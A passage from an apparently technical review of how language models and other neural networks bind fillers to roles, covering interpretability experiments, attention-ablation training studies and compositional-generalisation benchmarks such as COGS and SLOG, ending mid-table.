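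To test whether the model uses these slots, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter texts with one sentence per character, such as "Alice is tall." One text described Alice, Bob, Carol and David in that order, and they asked the model who came after Alice. A second version swapped Alice and Carol, which changed the answer from Bob to David. The researchers then copied the activity at Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. These sentences had the same words in both versions but followed different characters. The model shifted towards answering "David". Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values, as expected if a head finds Bob by looking for "the previous character was Alice".

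The same slot had virtually no effect on questions about individual characters:

| Question | Activity copied at the character's own sentence | Activity copied at the next character's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |

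A probe at Bob's sentence can read that Alice is tall, but the model doesn't use this information to answer "Who is tall?" A head's key matrix picks up only certain directions, and the heads that look for a tall character apparently pick up only the current-entity slot. This may help the model, because a head that matched "tall" in either slot would attend to Bob's sentence as well as Alice's, and the model might answer "Bob".

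The prior-entity slot also helped the model detect conflicts between neighbouring characters. The researchers added a direction that encoded the opposite trait for the previous character. This made the model more likely to report a conflict when they added it to the input of the feed-forward layers, but not when they added it to the keys and values. Attention may have brought the two traits to one position, but the feed-forward layers seem to have compared them.

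### Two subjects, one object

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested sentences that put pressure on a model to store two complete bindings in one place:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

The model had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares", for which the answer is "food". In a GPT-style model, the words before *food* can't contain information about it. The token *food*, or one after it, must therefore record both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. Marking *food* with Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming isn't enough, because the same marks would fit a sentence in which Bob prepares the food and Alice consumes it. The same ambiguity arises when one tensor product grid stores two events. A binding ID that ties both people to *food* would not resolve it.

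The experiment used 100 versions of the text, with four questions about each. It also had two control conditions. In the separated condition, each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." In the flipped condition, the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so the model could store one binding at *Alice* and the other at *Bob*.

Guessing between food and drinks would be right 50% of the time, but even 75% accuracy would not show that a model understood the sentences. A model that stores only the nearer subject for each object would store that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It could answer those two questions correctly and guess on the two about preparing, so it would average 75% without ever storing two bindings together.

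The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did barely better than chance. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, also made frequent mistakes, as did some commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect in the separated condition, and performance was also much better in the flipped condition.

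The controls show that the models could interpret the words and the questions. They don't fully establish that storing two bindings at one token was the problem, because "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is also an unusual construction, less familiar than "prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". A model that had seldom encountered the first construction might fail to parse Alice as preparing the food at all. A test with equally rare constructions that don't place two bindings at one token would help separate these explanations.

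It is also not known how the successful models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that they may combine each person and verb into a single vector, use matching slots for the two, or put one binding on *food* and the other on the full stop. Spreading the bindings over two tokens would avoid the problem without increasing what one token can hold. A model that reasons in writing can also avoid it by restating the text as separate sentences. The test required an immediate answer, so it provides little evidence about what models can do when they can reason first. But some models passed even under that restriction, so attention-based networks do not inevitably fail the test.

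### Finding an item and using it

When a model gives the wrong filler, it may have attended to the wrong token, or attended to the right one and misused the information there. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tried to separate these causes in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Gong gave the models the *N*-back task, a standard test of human working memory in which the subject reads a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. When *N* is 2, the role is "two letters back", and its filler changes with every new letter.

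In the 2-back task, a letter is a match if it is the same as the letter two places earlier, as in the last letter of "b, r, t, r". The last letter of "r, b, t, r" is a near miss, or lure, because the earlier *r* is three places back. The models wrongly accepted a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches. Their performance also fell steadily as *N*, the number of places back, increased.

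Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most and checked where they attended when the model missed a true match. They attended away from the right letter in only 7% to 16% of these cases. Often they attended to the right letter but their output favoured the wrong answer. In other cases, their output favoured the right answer but later layers lost it. Linear probes could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' answers did so only slightly better than chance. The models had therefore computed information that they failed to use, as with the prior-entity slot.

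However, these heads do not seem to retrieve letters by their role. When the current letter did not match the target, they attended to the target only about 25% of the time. They apparently attend to another copy of the current letter wherever it is, and other parts of the network have to determine whether it was the right distance away. On a true match, that copy is the target, so attention to it doesn't show that the heads can find whatever is two places back.

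Gong then compared two remedies, measuring performance by *d′*, which is 0 at chance and rises as the model better distinguishes matches from non-matches. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised *d′* by a median of 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the target raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, this erasure raised *d′* on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38. Gong concludes that the content of competing items corrupts the decision after attention has selected the target.

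This conclusion is well supported for missed matches but less so for lures. In over 90% of the cases where the model accepted a lure, the heads attended to a neighbouring item, usually the lure itself. Sharpening their attention would make them attend to the lure more strongly. Erasing every letter but the target removes the lure, which would help whether the fault lay in attention or in a later step. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer false matches.

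Attention-based networks can avoid these failures. In networks trained only on this task, a single attention layer got worse as *N* increased, but two layers with suitable information about position did well at every *N* from 1 to 6. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, where the next layer compares the two. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, also found that a two-layer transformer could learn such tasks perfectly, while much larger pretrained models could not do them reliably. They found that the pretrained models mix several items together in their representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones. Training on ordinary text evidently doesn't produce the clean solution that the architecture allows.

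The capacity task shows a similar gap. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that transformers with about 5 million parameters could learn to handle nearly four pairs when trained directly on the task. That is close to the threshold of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, although the two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Among the small networks that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs required four to six times as many training steps.

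## Training experiments that change or remove attention

Researchers can also test whether attention is responsible for binding by training small networks from scratch. They can change or remove the attention, retrain the network on the same data and compare the results. Changing the data and keeping the network the same has sometimes made a bigger difference.

### Memory and new fillers

An early experiment of this kind, *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* (2021), tested four recurrent networks on stories set in a coffee shop. In one story, Alice sits down with Bob, and Chris performs a poem. The network must then name the poet. Each word was a random vector, so the names contained no information about their roles. The order of events also varied, so most roles had no fixed place in the story.

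Two of the networks had a separate memory. One used fast weights, a matrix that the network updates after each word by adding a product of vectors, much as linear attention does. The other, the Differentiable Neural Computer, learned to write to and read from 128 memory slots. The remaining two were a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores.

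The researchers first trained the networks with six possible fillers for each role. All four did far better than chance on new stories about those fillers, but scored 0% on stories with unfamiliar fillers because they always answered with a filler from training. The researchers then generated new fillers for every training story. Both networks with a separate memory learned to answer questions about all six roles in test stories with new fillers. The LSTM could name only the main character, who always appeared at the same point in the story, and the plain network could not reliably answer any question. An LSTM with 50 times as many units, or with three layers, was still right only 25% to 30% of the time. Answering only the main-character questions correctly would give a score of about 21%.

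So both the design of the network and the variety of fillers mattered. The networks with a separate memory could also put familiar fillers in new roles. In another experiment, each filler was missing from one role during training and appeared only in that role in the test, and both networks scored 100%. But no network succeeded consistently when the events came in a radically different order, which suggests that the roles they had learned depended on the usual sequence of events.

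Miller, Naderi and colleagues ran similar tests on transformers in *Attention Is Not Enough*. Their networks had to read and reproduce three-word sentences containing an agent, a verb and a patient. An outer network, trained beforehand, converted letters into word vectors and back. An inner network combined the three vectors into a representation of the sentence and recovered the words from it. This setup allowed the inner network to receive words it had never encountered. Miller and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers with an "indirection" model, which has three memory slots and learns by trial and error which one to use for each role.

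| What was new in the test | LSTM | Transformer | Indirection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination of words | Over 90% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Words that had never appeared together | Over 90% | About 100% | About 100% |
| A familiar word in a new role | Below 40% | About 100% | About 100% |
| A word absent from training | Below 65% | Most letters right, but poor on whole words | About 100% |

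Miller and colleagues conclude from the last test that the transformer cannot bind symbols. But it passed the third test, which comes closest to the first type of composability. Its high score for letters in the last test suggests that it may often have put the right word in the right place but reproduced the word's vector imprecisely. The indirection model avoids this problem because it stores the vector and returns it. The inner networks also trained on only 200 sentences, with at most 600 different words. In the coffee-shop experiment, widening the range of fillers turned failure into success, but Miller and colleagues did not vary this range.

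### Letting roles direct attention

A standard transformer has to learn keys that depend on the role and not on the filler. *Systematicity Emerges in Transformers when Abstract Grammatical Roles Guide Attention* (Chakravarthy, Russin and O'Reilly, 2022) describes a transformer with this property built in. One stream of vectors, the role stream, produces the queries and keys, and a second, the filler stream, produces the values. The filler stream cannot affect where the network attends, and the role stream can affect the output only by directing attention.

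They tested it on a version of SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions. During training, "jump" appeared only as a command on its own, while other verbs appeared in longer commands such as "walk twice". The test used longer commands with "jump". The role stream received a label for each word. All the action verbs shared one label, and every other word had its own.

| Input to the filler stream | Input to the role stream | Accuracy on new "jump" commands |
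|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, no separate streams | | 0.19% |
| Words | Words | 2.8% |
| Role labels | Words | 0.22% |
| Words | Role labels | 92.7% |

All four versions got 100% on a random selection of commands, so each could learn the basic task. Separating the streams wasn't enough without the labels, and the labels helped only when they controlled attention. This is good evidence that standard attention fails here because its queries and keys depend too much on particular words.

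The best result also required the network to discard attention weights below 0.08 and to train on an additional objective, predicting the roles of the output actions. Accuracy was about 86% with either change alone, but with neither it averaged 16.2% and varied widely between runs. Accuracy also fell when words such as "left" and "right" shared a label.

The labels also told the network that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", which is much of what it needed to learn. Chakravarthy and colleagues did not test a standard transformer that received both the words and the labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the separate streams and how much from the labels. The separate streams are also not necessary for a high score, because a large pretrained transformer without them had already scored 98.3% on the same test.

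### Varying the data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied both the data and the architecture. They trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns like those Yang and colleagues gave to large models, but with only one example in each five-token prompt. In the prompt "iac ilege iac ks ixe", the example follows the ABA rule, so the answer is *ks*. If it followed the ABB rule, the answer would be *ixe*.

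Their main measure, the flip rate, tests whether a network has an internal code for the rule that works with any tokens:

1. Take the vector at the third token, where the two rules first differ, and average it over 1,000 ABA prompts. Do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The particular tokens cancel out, leaving the difference between the rules.
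3. Add this difference at the third token of a new prompt, in every layer.
4. Count how often the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

In the example, the answer would have to change from *ks* to *ixe*, although the prompt itself is still an ABA prompt.

Li and Webb first used a transformer with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They made the training data more varied in four ways, and each change raised the flip rate.

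| What they varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Trained on only 200 prompts, the network memorised them and failed on new ones. The second comparison varied how many tokens were tied to a role, meaning that they appeared only as A or only as B during training. The networks answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly however many tokens were tied. But when every token was tied, half to A and half to B, a network could work out a token's role from its identity. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles. Networks with 100 tokens, all tied to a role, failed the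 reversed test, while networks with much larger vocabularies passed it, perhaps because learning the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning the rule.

Two of the comparisons in the table are less clear than they look. For tied tokens, Li and Webb measured the flip rate on the reversed prompts, which the network often got wrong even before they altered its vectors. A low rate could therefore be partly due to those errors rather than the lack of a code for the rule. The set of ten rules also used five-token examples, such as ABCBA, while the set of two used three-token examples, so the longer patterns may have contributed to the increase from 5% to 95%.

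Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued, though with 50 tokens this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. The contrast between two rules and ten is therefore in how early the code develops, rather than whether it develops at all. A much smaller transformer, with two layers of two heads, already had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate with 50 tokens. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut that the larger network used first.

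### Removing attention

Li and Webb then kept the data varied, with 10,000 tokens and no token tied to a role, and changed the network.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feed-forward weights for each position | 100% |
| One vector serving as query, key and value | 100% |
| A small network in place of the dot product of query and key | About 90% |
| No attention | 100% |

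The network without attention joined all the token vectors into one list of 1,024 numbers and passed it through four feed-forward blocks. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. As with the transformer, tying tokens to roles lowered the flip rate, and a small vocabulary made the network fail the reversed test.

The transformer reached full accuracy in about 20,000 training steps and the network without attention in about 40,000. Li and Webb call this a modest advantage for attention. But the transformer may not have needed less computation in total, because it had 94 million parameters to the other network's 17 million and so used more computation per step.

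They found the same pattern in a test of entities and attributes. The prompts used arbitrary tokens but had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". They looked for binding IDs, the abstract tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found in LLaMA. At the final *Bob*, they replaced the average vector for "first pair" with the one for "second pair", or the reverse, and counted how often the network gave the other entity's attribute. They calculated the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half.

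The transformer's flip rate was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, and 44% when each token could be only one of the two. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. A network without attention, this time with eight blocks, also reached 100%. Ordinary language resembles the 44% condition, since "Alice" is almost always a name and "tall" almost never is, yet large language models still develop binding IDs. They presumably get enough variety from other features of their training data, such as the number of different names.

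### How far the result extends

These experiments show that a network without attention can develop a code for a rule or a binding that works with unfamiliar tokens. Attention also isn't enough to guarantee such a code, because a transformer with attention relied on shortcuts when its training data lacked variety. However, the experiments used problems that make little use of attention's strengths.

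Every token had a fixed position, so a network could tell ABA from ABB just by checking whether the third token matched the first, and answer the question about Bob just by checking whether the fifth matched the third. A feed-forward network can devote some of its weights to one such comparison. But if a match could occur anywhere in a text of 100 tokens, there would be 4,950 possible pairs of positions, and a network without attention would have to learn to compare each pair separately. An attention head applies the same query and key matrices at every position, so what it learns about one pair carries over to the others. Similarly, in the coffee-shop experiment, the LSTM could retrieve the one filler that always appeared in the same place, but only networks with a separate memory could retrieve the rest.

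The tasks also involve only sameness, which may be why a network could use one vector as query, key and value. When queries and keys are identical, the score of token 1 with token 3 always equals the score of token 3 with token 1, which works for "is the same as" but not for "comes before". In *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) trained networks to learn an order among 64 random vectors from half of the possible pairs, then tested them on unseen pairs. A plain feed-forward network and a network that used the same encoding for both sides of the comparison failed completely. Networks with separate encodings, like the queries and keys of standard attention, learned the order.

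So the architecture can matter a lot on some tasks. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, because half of the pairs is about 2,000 examples, while Li and Webb compared architectures on five million prompts. A feed-forward network might learn the order from more examples.

The trained transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, which identify a token's role, but not the heads that large models use to retrieve a filler by its role. This is the most important omission because attention is supposed to contribute to compositionality through this retrieval. If the transformer doesn't use attention for this step, removing attention can't show whether the step requires it. Li and Webb think the missing heads may need a greater variety of rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, to develop.

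Equal flip rates also do not show that the two networks use the same mechanism. In the transformer, Li and Webb altered only the vector at the third token, so the rest of the network had to use the altered vector when processing the query. The network without attention has no separate vector for each position, so they altered its entire hidden vector in every block. That vector includes anything the network has already computed about the answer, such as "copy the fourth token". Changing it could therefore switch the answer directly, without changing any encoding of the third token's role. Li and Webb leave open how this network solves the task.

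Longer inputs would test attention more fairly. For example, a prompt could contain two to twenty pairs with irrelevant tokens between them, and the test could place matching tokens at positions where they never matched in training. If a network without attention still had a high flip rate, the case against attention would be much stronger. Nested inputs would test whether a network can apply what it has learned about tokens to groups of tokens. In an ABA pattern where each A is itself an ABB sequence, the network has to compare whole groups while keeping track of the order inside them. Neither of Li and Webb's tasks requires this, so their results don't directly show whether a network can handle compounds.

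### Attention with more structure built in

Even if ordinary networks can learn to bind, building more structure into attention may help them learn from less data. Altabaa and colleagues designed a transformer module called the Abstractor for this purpose. It computes attention weights from the objects as usual but replaces the objects' values with "symbols", vectors that identify an object without describing it. In the simplest version, an object's symbol is its position in the sequence. A head that looks for identical tokens would, at the second *iac* in "iac ilege iac", return the symbol for "first item", not a copy of *iac*. Li and Webb describe symbol abstraction heads as a version of this module that transformers develop by themselves.

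In Chakravarthy and colleagues' arrangement, roles directed the attention and the values held the content. The Abstractor reverses this, so its output describes how objects are related but not what they are. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) contrasts that output with standard attention, which passes the objects' own features on to later processing. The Abstractor can't retrieve *python* for the role of agent, so most tasks require ordinary attention alongside it.

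In one experiment, networks had to sort ten random objects into an order they had learned from examples. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than either a standard transformer or an otherwise identical network with ordinary values. Training on a similar sorting task beforehand helped the Abstractor but not the transformer. On five kinds of mathematics problem, such as expanding polynomials, a combination of the Abstractor and ordinary attention also learned faster than a transformer with about the same number of parameters. These gains were smaller but consistent. Altabaa and colleagues also describe stacking Abstractors so that a later one computes relations between relations, which is closer to what a compound needs, but they did not use this arrangement in the sorting or mathematics experiments.

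*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) builds tensor products into attention. It represents each object as a sum of tensor products of role and filler vectors, such as colour with yellow and shape with triangle. An attention head first finds the objects that have a given filler in a given role, such as those whose colour is yellow. It then extracts the filler of another role, such as shape, transforms it and binds it to a new role. Ordinary attention returns the filler without binding it to a new role.

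In their main task, the network receives two objects and an instruction to transfer one property from the second to the first. Given a green square, a red circle and the instruction "colour", it should produce a red square. The researchers left all red squares out of the training data. TPR-Attention had a lower error on red squares than one layer of ordinary attention or a feed-forward network with residual connections. It also did better when they added a component that mixed shape and colour, which usually makes new combinations harder. The paper reports error curves, not success rates, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage would be in practice.

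As with Chakravarthy and colleagues' labels, the network received information that a standard network has to discover, because Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz supplied each object's properties as separate role-filler pairs with orthogonal roles instead of an image. They tested a single layer and warn that the advantage may disappear when layers are stacked. Memory could also be a problem, because the method sums the tensor product of each object with itself. Storing that sum explicitly would take a million numbers for objects of 1,000 numbers each.

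### Several heads as one code

Standard attention may contribute to binding in another way, through the combination of its heads. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, rearrange the usual formula to show this. A hypernetwork is a network that sets the weights of another network. For one position, the combined output of all the heads in a layer is the sum over tokens *j* of

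(*a*₁ⱼ**M**₁ + *a*₂ⱼ**M**₂ + …)**x**ⱼ

Here **x**ⱼ is the vector of token *j*, *a*₁ⱼ is the first head's attention weight on that token, and **M**₁ is the product of the first head's output and value matrices. The weights a token receives from the different heads therefore form a code that determines which operation the layer applies to it.

Suppose **M**₁ writes an animal into a subspace for agents and **M**₂ writes it into a subspace for patients. If *python* receives weights of 1 from the first head and 0 from the second, the layer stores it as the agent. If the weights are reversed, the layer stores it as the patient. The same two matrices work for any animal. On this account, attention helps bind fillers as well as retrieve them, and a layer can reuse its operations in new combinations.

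To test the idea, Schug and colleagues created number puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing panel of a three-by-three grid. Each panel contained four numbers, and each number followed one of eight rules along its row, such as addition. The networks trained on three quarters of the possible rule combinations and were tested on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if all four numbers were right.

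A simple classifier could often identify from the code which rule the network was applying, even when the combination of rules was new, which supports the claim that networks reuse operations. Networks with only one head, which can't combine several matrices, did noticeably worse on new combinations. But a single head also can't attend to different tokens for different purposes, and this limit alone could explain the drop.

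Schug and colleagues also strengthened the supposed mechanism in a variant of linear attention called HYLA. It adds a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, and normalises the weights across heads instead of across tokens. HYLA has no extra parameters, but did better than softmax and linear attention when networks were small or were trained on fewer puzzles. With enough data and large enough networks, all three solved about 80% of the puzzles that used new combinations.

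In a second task, the networks had to infer logical functions from examples. HYLA again performed best as the researchers held out more combinations of known terms, but none of the networks could handle functions made from terms absent from training. The type of attention therefore had more effect on how much training a network needed than on what it could eventually do. Schug and colleagues did not test a network without attention, so their results can't show whether these abilities depend on it.

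### Whether symbols have to be built in

Griffiths and colleagues argue that a network can acquire symbol-like abilities without built-in symbols. They accept that new architectures alone don't ensure systematic generalisation, because networks can fail at it even when trained on perfectly systematic data. They attribute much of the recent progress to larger networks, more data and meta-learning. Meta-learning trains a network to generalise from a few examples by giving it many small learning problems, each with its own examples and test questions.

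Each of Li and Webb's prompts contains an example of a rule and a question that uses different tokens, so a network that has learned only what particular tokens usually do will eventually fail. Generating new fillers for every coffee-shop story had the same effect. Varied data is so important partly because it makes shortcuts based on particular fillers less useful, and so rewards a network for separating roles from fillers.

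Griffiths and colleagues attribute more to the architecture than Li and Webb do. They point out that in a transformer, information at one position can direct attention to another, which resembles how a symbolic program looks up an address in memory. They think this helps transformers recombine what they know, and that transformers have been important to the success of meta-learning. Li and Webb's results don't contradict this, since looking up an address matters less when each item is always in the same place.

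However, symbols still play a part even when they are not built into the network, because language models learn from data that symbolic systems produced. These models train on trillions of words, whereas people learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on that smaller amount have weaker linguistic abilities, and networks trained on the kind of input children receive do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks need so much experience of symbolic systems, and suggest that new architectures might learn from less.

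The Abstractor and HYLA offer some support for this suggestion, because their clearest advantage was that they needed less training data. But the evidence comes mainly from sorting tasks, puzzles and mathematics problems. When Schug and colleagues trained language models with HYLA on 130 billion tokens of text, the models did better than those with linear attention but only about as well as those with standard softmax attention.

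## Tests on new combinations of known parts

If a network has learned to bind fillers to roles, it should handle combinations that never occurred in its training. Researchers test this by leaving some combinations out of the training data, either pairings of a known word with a known role or whole structures whose parts the network knows. Results have differed greatly between these two kinds of test.

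The "jump" test in SCAN, the command-translation task on which Chakravarthy and colleagues' standard transformer failed, was an influential early example. When Lake and Baroni published SCAN in 2018, their recurrent networks were almost perfect on a random selection of new commands, but the best network correctly translated only about 1% of the longer commands containing "jump".

### Known words and new structures

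Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test that is closer to ordinary English and separates the two kinds of novelty. A network reads a sentence and has to write out its meaning in a logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the right answer is

*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and the star stands for "the". Item 1, the hedgehog, is the agent of event 2, the eating. Item 4, the cake, is the theme, the thing the action affects. The answer therefore lists the role-filler bindings explicitly, and it counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

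The training set has 24,155 examples. The test covers 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences for each. In 18 of them, which Kim and Linzen call lexical generalisation, a known word appears in a known structure that it never appeared in during training. The other three require structural generalisation, because the sentence structure itself is new. The table lists four of the lexical kinds and then all three structural ones. The last column gives results for networks trained on 100 examples of each critical word instead of one.

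| In training | In the test | Transformer | With 100 examples per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog | 31% | 86% |
| Henry liked a cockroach | The cockroach ate the bat | 87% | 86% |
| shark (as a single word) | A shark examined the child | 17% | 83% |
| The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | 99% | 99% |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned | 0% | 0% |
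| Up to two nested "that" clauses | Three to twelve | 0% | 0% |
| Up to two nested phrases such as "in the bottle" | Three to twelve | 0% | 0% |

The transformer got 96% of ordinary new sentences right but only 35% of the new combinations, averaging about 41% on the lexical kinds and 0% on the structural ones. The extra examples raised the overall score on new combinations to 63%, but all of the gain came from the lexical kinds. These examples contained no modified subjects or deeper nesting, so they could hardly have helped with the structural kinds.

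This division roughly matches the two types of composability. To interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog", a network must put a familiar noun into a role that many other nouns have filled. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes such tests as filling fixed templates, which is close to the first type. "The cake on the table burned" requires more and is closer to the second type, because the thing that burned is a compound with its own internal relation, and no compound like it filled that role in training.

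The division between lexical and structural tests is imperfect in both directions. "A muffin was blessed" counts as lexical, although the network has to rearrange the roles around a verb it has seen only in active sentences. It can do so because it has learned the passive pattern from other verbs. Tests of deeper nesting also use longer sentences, so a network may fail them for reasons that have little to do with structure.

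### Gains that stopped at the lexical tests

Kim and Linzen concluded that a network would need a stronger bias towards structure than transformers have. However, much of the lexical failure occurred because they stopped training once the loss on ordinary sentences no longer improved, and a network can keep getting better at new combinations long after that.

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, report that in 2021 Csordás and colleagues raised the transformer's overall score from 35% to 81% by changing the training time and how position was encoded. The improved networks got 95% on the lexical kinds but 0% on all three structural kinds. A network that mastered every lexical kind and failed every structural one would score 86%, so the average is a very weak measure of performance on the structural kinds.

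On COGS, the longer training seems to have mattered more than the position encoding. Wu and colleagues used a transformer with less than half as many parameters as Kim and Linzen's. They trained it for a fixed 300 passes through the data, and it also scored 81%. It used absolute positions ("third word"), and switching to relative ones ("two words back") did not help. But on SCAN, relative positions helped a lot with commands that required longer outputs than any in training.

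The notation in COGS also affected accuracy. A variable such as x4 consists of three separate symbols, and the first two never change. In training, "x" followed a comma about ten times as often as the most common name, "Emma", so the network tended to write "x" where a name belonged. When Wu and colleagues deleted the two constant symbols, accuracy rose from 74% to 92% on names that had been subjects in training and were now objects, and from 62% to 81% on names that had occurred only as single words. The deletion left the bindings the same, so part of the original shortfall had nothing to do with binding.

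Sikarwar and colleagues found in 2022 that a single attention layer with one head generalised to new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, a network trained on red circles and blue squares might have to find a red square. One head can do this because its attention score can add a match on colour to a match on shape, and neither match depends on the other.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to train a transformer on many small invented grammars, each with a few examples and some new instructions to interpret, much as in Tang, Lake and Jazayeri's experiment. They also gave people instructions of this kind, in invented words that stood for coloured circles. People followed the grammar's rules in about 81% of answers and the network in about 82%, and the network also learned to make similar mistakes. The same method brought the error rate on the lexical part of COGS below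 1%, but it failed every test of the three structural kinds, as Csordás and colleagues' networks had. Practice with many grammars taught the network to give new words familiar roles, but this did not carry over to new structures.

### Problems with the structural tests

Almost every network scored exactly zero, which is suspicious, and Wu and colleagues traced much of this failure to details of COGS unrelated to meaning.

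With nested clauses, the main problem was length. Deeper sentences are longer, and since COGS numbers its variables by word position, the answers contain numbers that never occurred in training. If the highest number in training was 47, the network has only random values for 48. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences end to end and renumbered the variables, which gave the network long sequences and high numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 such additions, accuracy on deep nesting rose far above the best published results, which had been 25% for clauses and 35% for phrases such as "in the bottle". Kim and Linzen's error analysis also suggests that length was the problem. In 90% of the failures on nesting, the network ended its answer too early, and in only 0.5% the structure was right but the numbering was wrong.

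The numbering caused a different problem in the short sentence "The cake on the table burned." In training, phrases such as "on the plate" always followed the verb, so a modified noun always had a fairly high number. The correct list of relations for the test sentence begins with the link between cake and table, but none of the network's answers began with a link of that kind. Moving the object to the front of some sentences ("The box in the tent Emma was lended") and inserting "um" throughout others gave modified nouns lower numbers, and accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5%.

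Results from T5, a language model from Google, give another reason to doubt that the zero reflects a failure to understand such sentences. T5 was trained on large amounts of English, which must have included countless subjects like "the cake on the table", but it still scored 0% on them after further training on COGS. It had presumably learned the English structure but failed to express it in the new notation.

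The test is also arguably unfair. A learner that only meets "on the plate" after objects might reasonably conclude that subjects can't have such phrases, since languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways. Children get a little more help than COGS gives. In a sample of speech to children that Kim and Linzen examined, such phrases modified the subject 13 times and the object over 100 times, and many more occurred in sentence fragments. A network that fails this item has not generalized as the researchers intended, but the data did not require that generalization.

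*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) removes several of these problems. It extends COGS to 17 structural kinds, including relative clauses and questions with a new gap ("Who did Noah give the cake to?"). Its training set includes noun phrases such as "the cat on the table" as separate items, so that modified nouns also occur at low positions. The training set also covers nesting of depth zero to two and of depth four, while the test uses depth three. Sentence length can't explain a failure at depth three, because the network has already been trained on longer sentences.

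Results on SLOG were still poor. The best transformer averaged 40.6%, although the models tested included T5 and LLaMA, both pretrained on large amounts of text. A parser with explicit representations of linguistic structure reached 70.8%. The transformers tended to repeat stretches of notation that were common in training and to link a verb to a nearby noun when the right one was further away. The parser did well on the kinds of structural generalization taken from COGS but struggled with gaps, which its design could not fully represent. SLOG is hard for people too, since it nests clauses up to 12 deep, while ordinary language rarely nests a clause in the middle of another more than twice, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held".

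### Adding variety to the structures

Wu and colleagues had also made a more drastic change to the training data, adding phrases like "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects. Accuracy on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" rose to 24.7%, or to 82.7% when the notation used the same symbol for the new phrases as for "on the table". But with the shared symbol, "painting" works just like another preposition, so the network has in effect been trained on modified subjects and only has to substitute a different word.

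Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that positions did not explain even the smaller gain. They repeated the experiment with separate symbols and kept the new phrases only on subjects. If the network had just needed low positions, this should have worked equally well. Accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 32.0% when the phrases occurred on both subjects and objects.

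Their explanation is that the network needs evidence that noun phrases form a single category, whose members can all go in the same places. A new kind of phrase supplies that evidence only if it occurs both where the network saw "the cake on the plate" in training and where the test will put it. They use "type diversity" to mean the number of different constructions that can build a phrase of a given type. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase, which could explain why transformers learn to treat nouns as interchangeable but not noun phrases. Patel and colleagues had shown the same effect for words, since adding more verbs to SCAN was enough for transformers to handle "jump" almost perfectly.

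To test the idea, Moisio and colleagues added one construction after another to COGS and trained 12 networks on each version. They used a slightly different notation and ignored the order of the items in an answer. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing (but as much text as the larger versions) | 1.7% |
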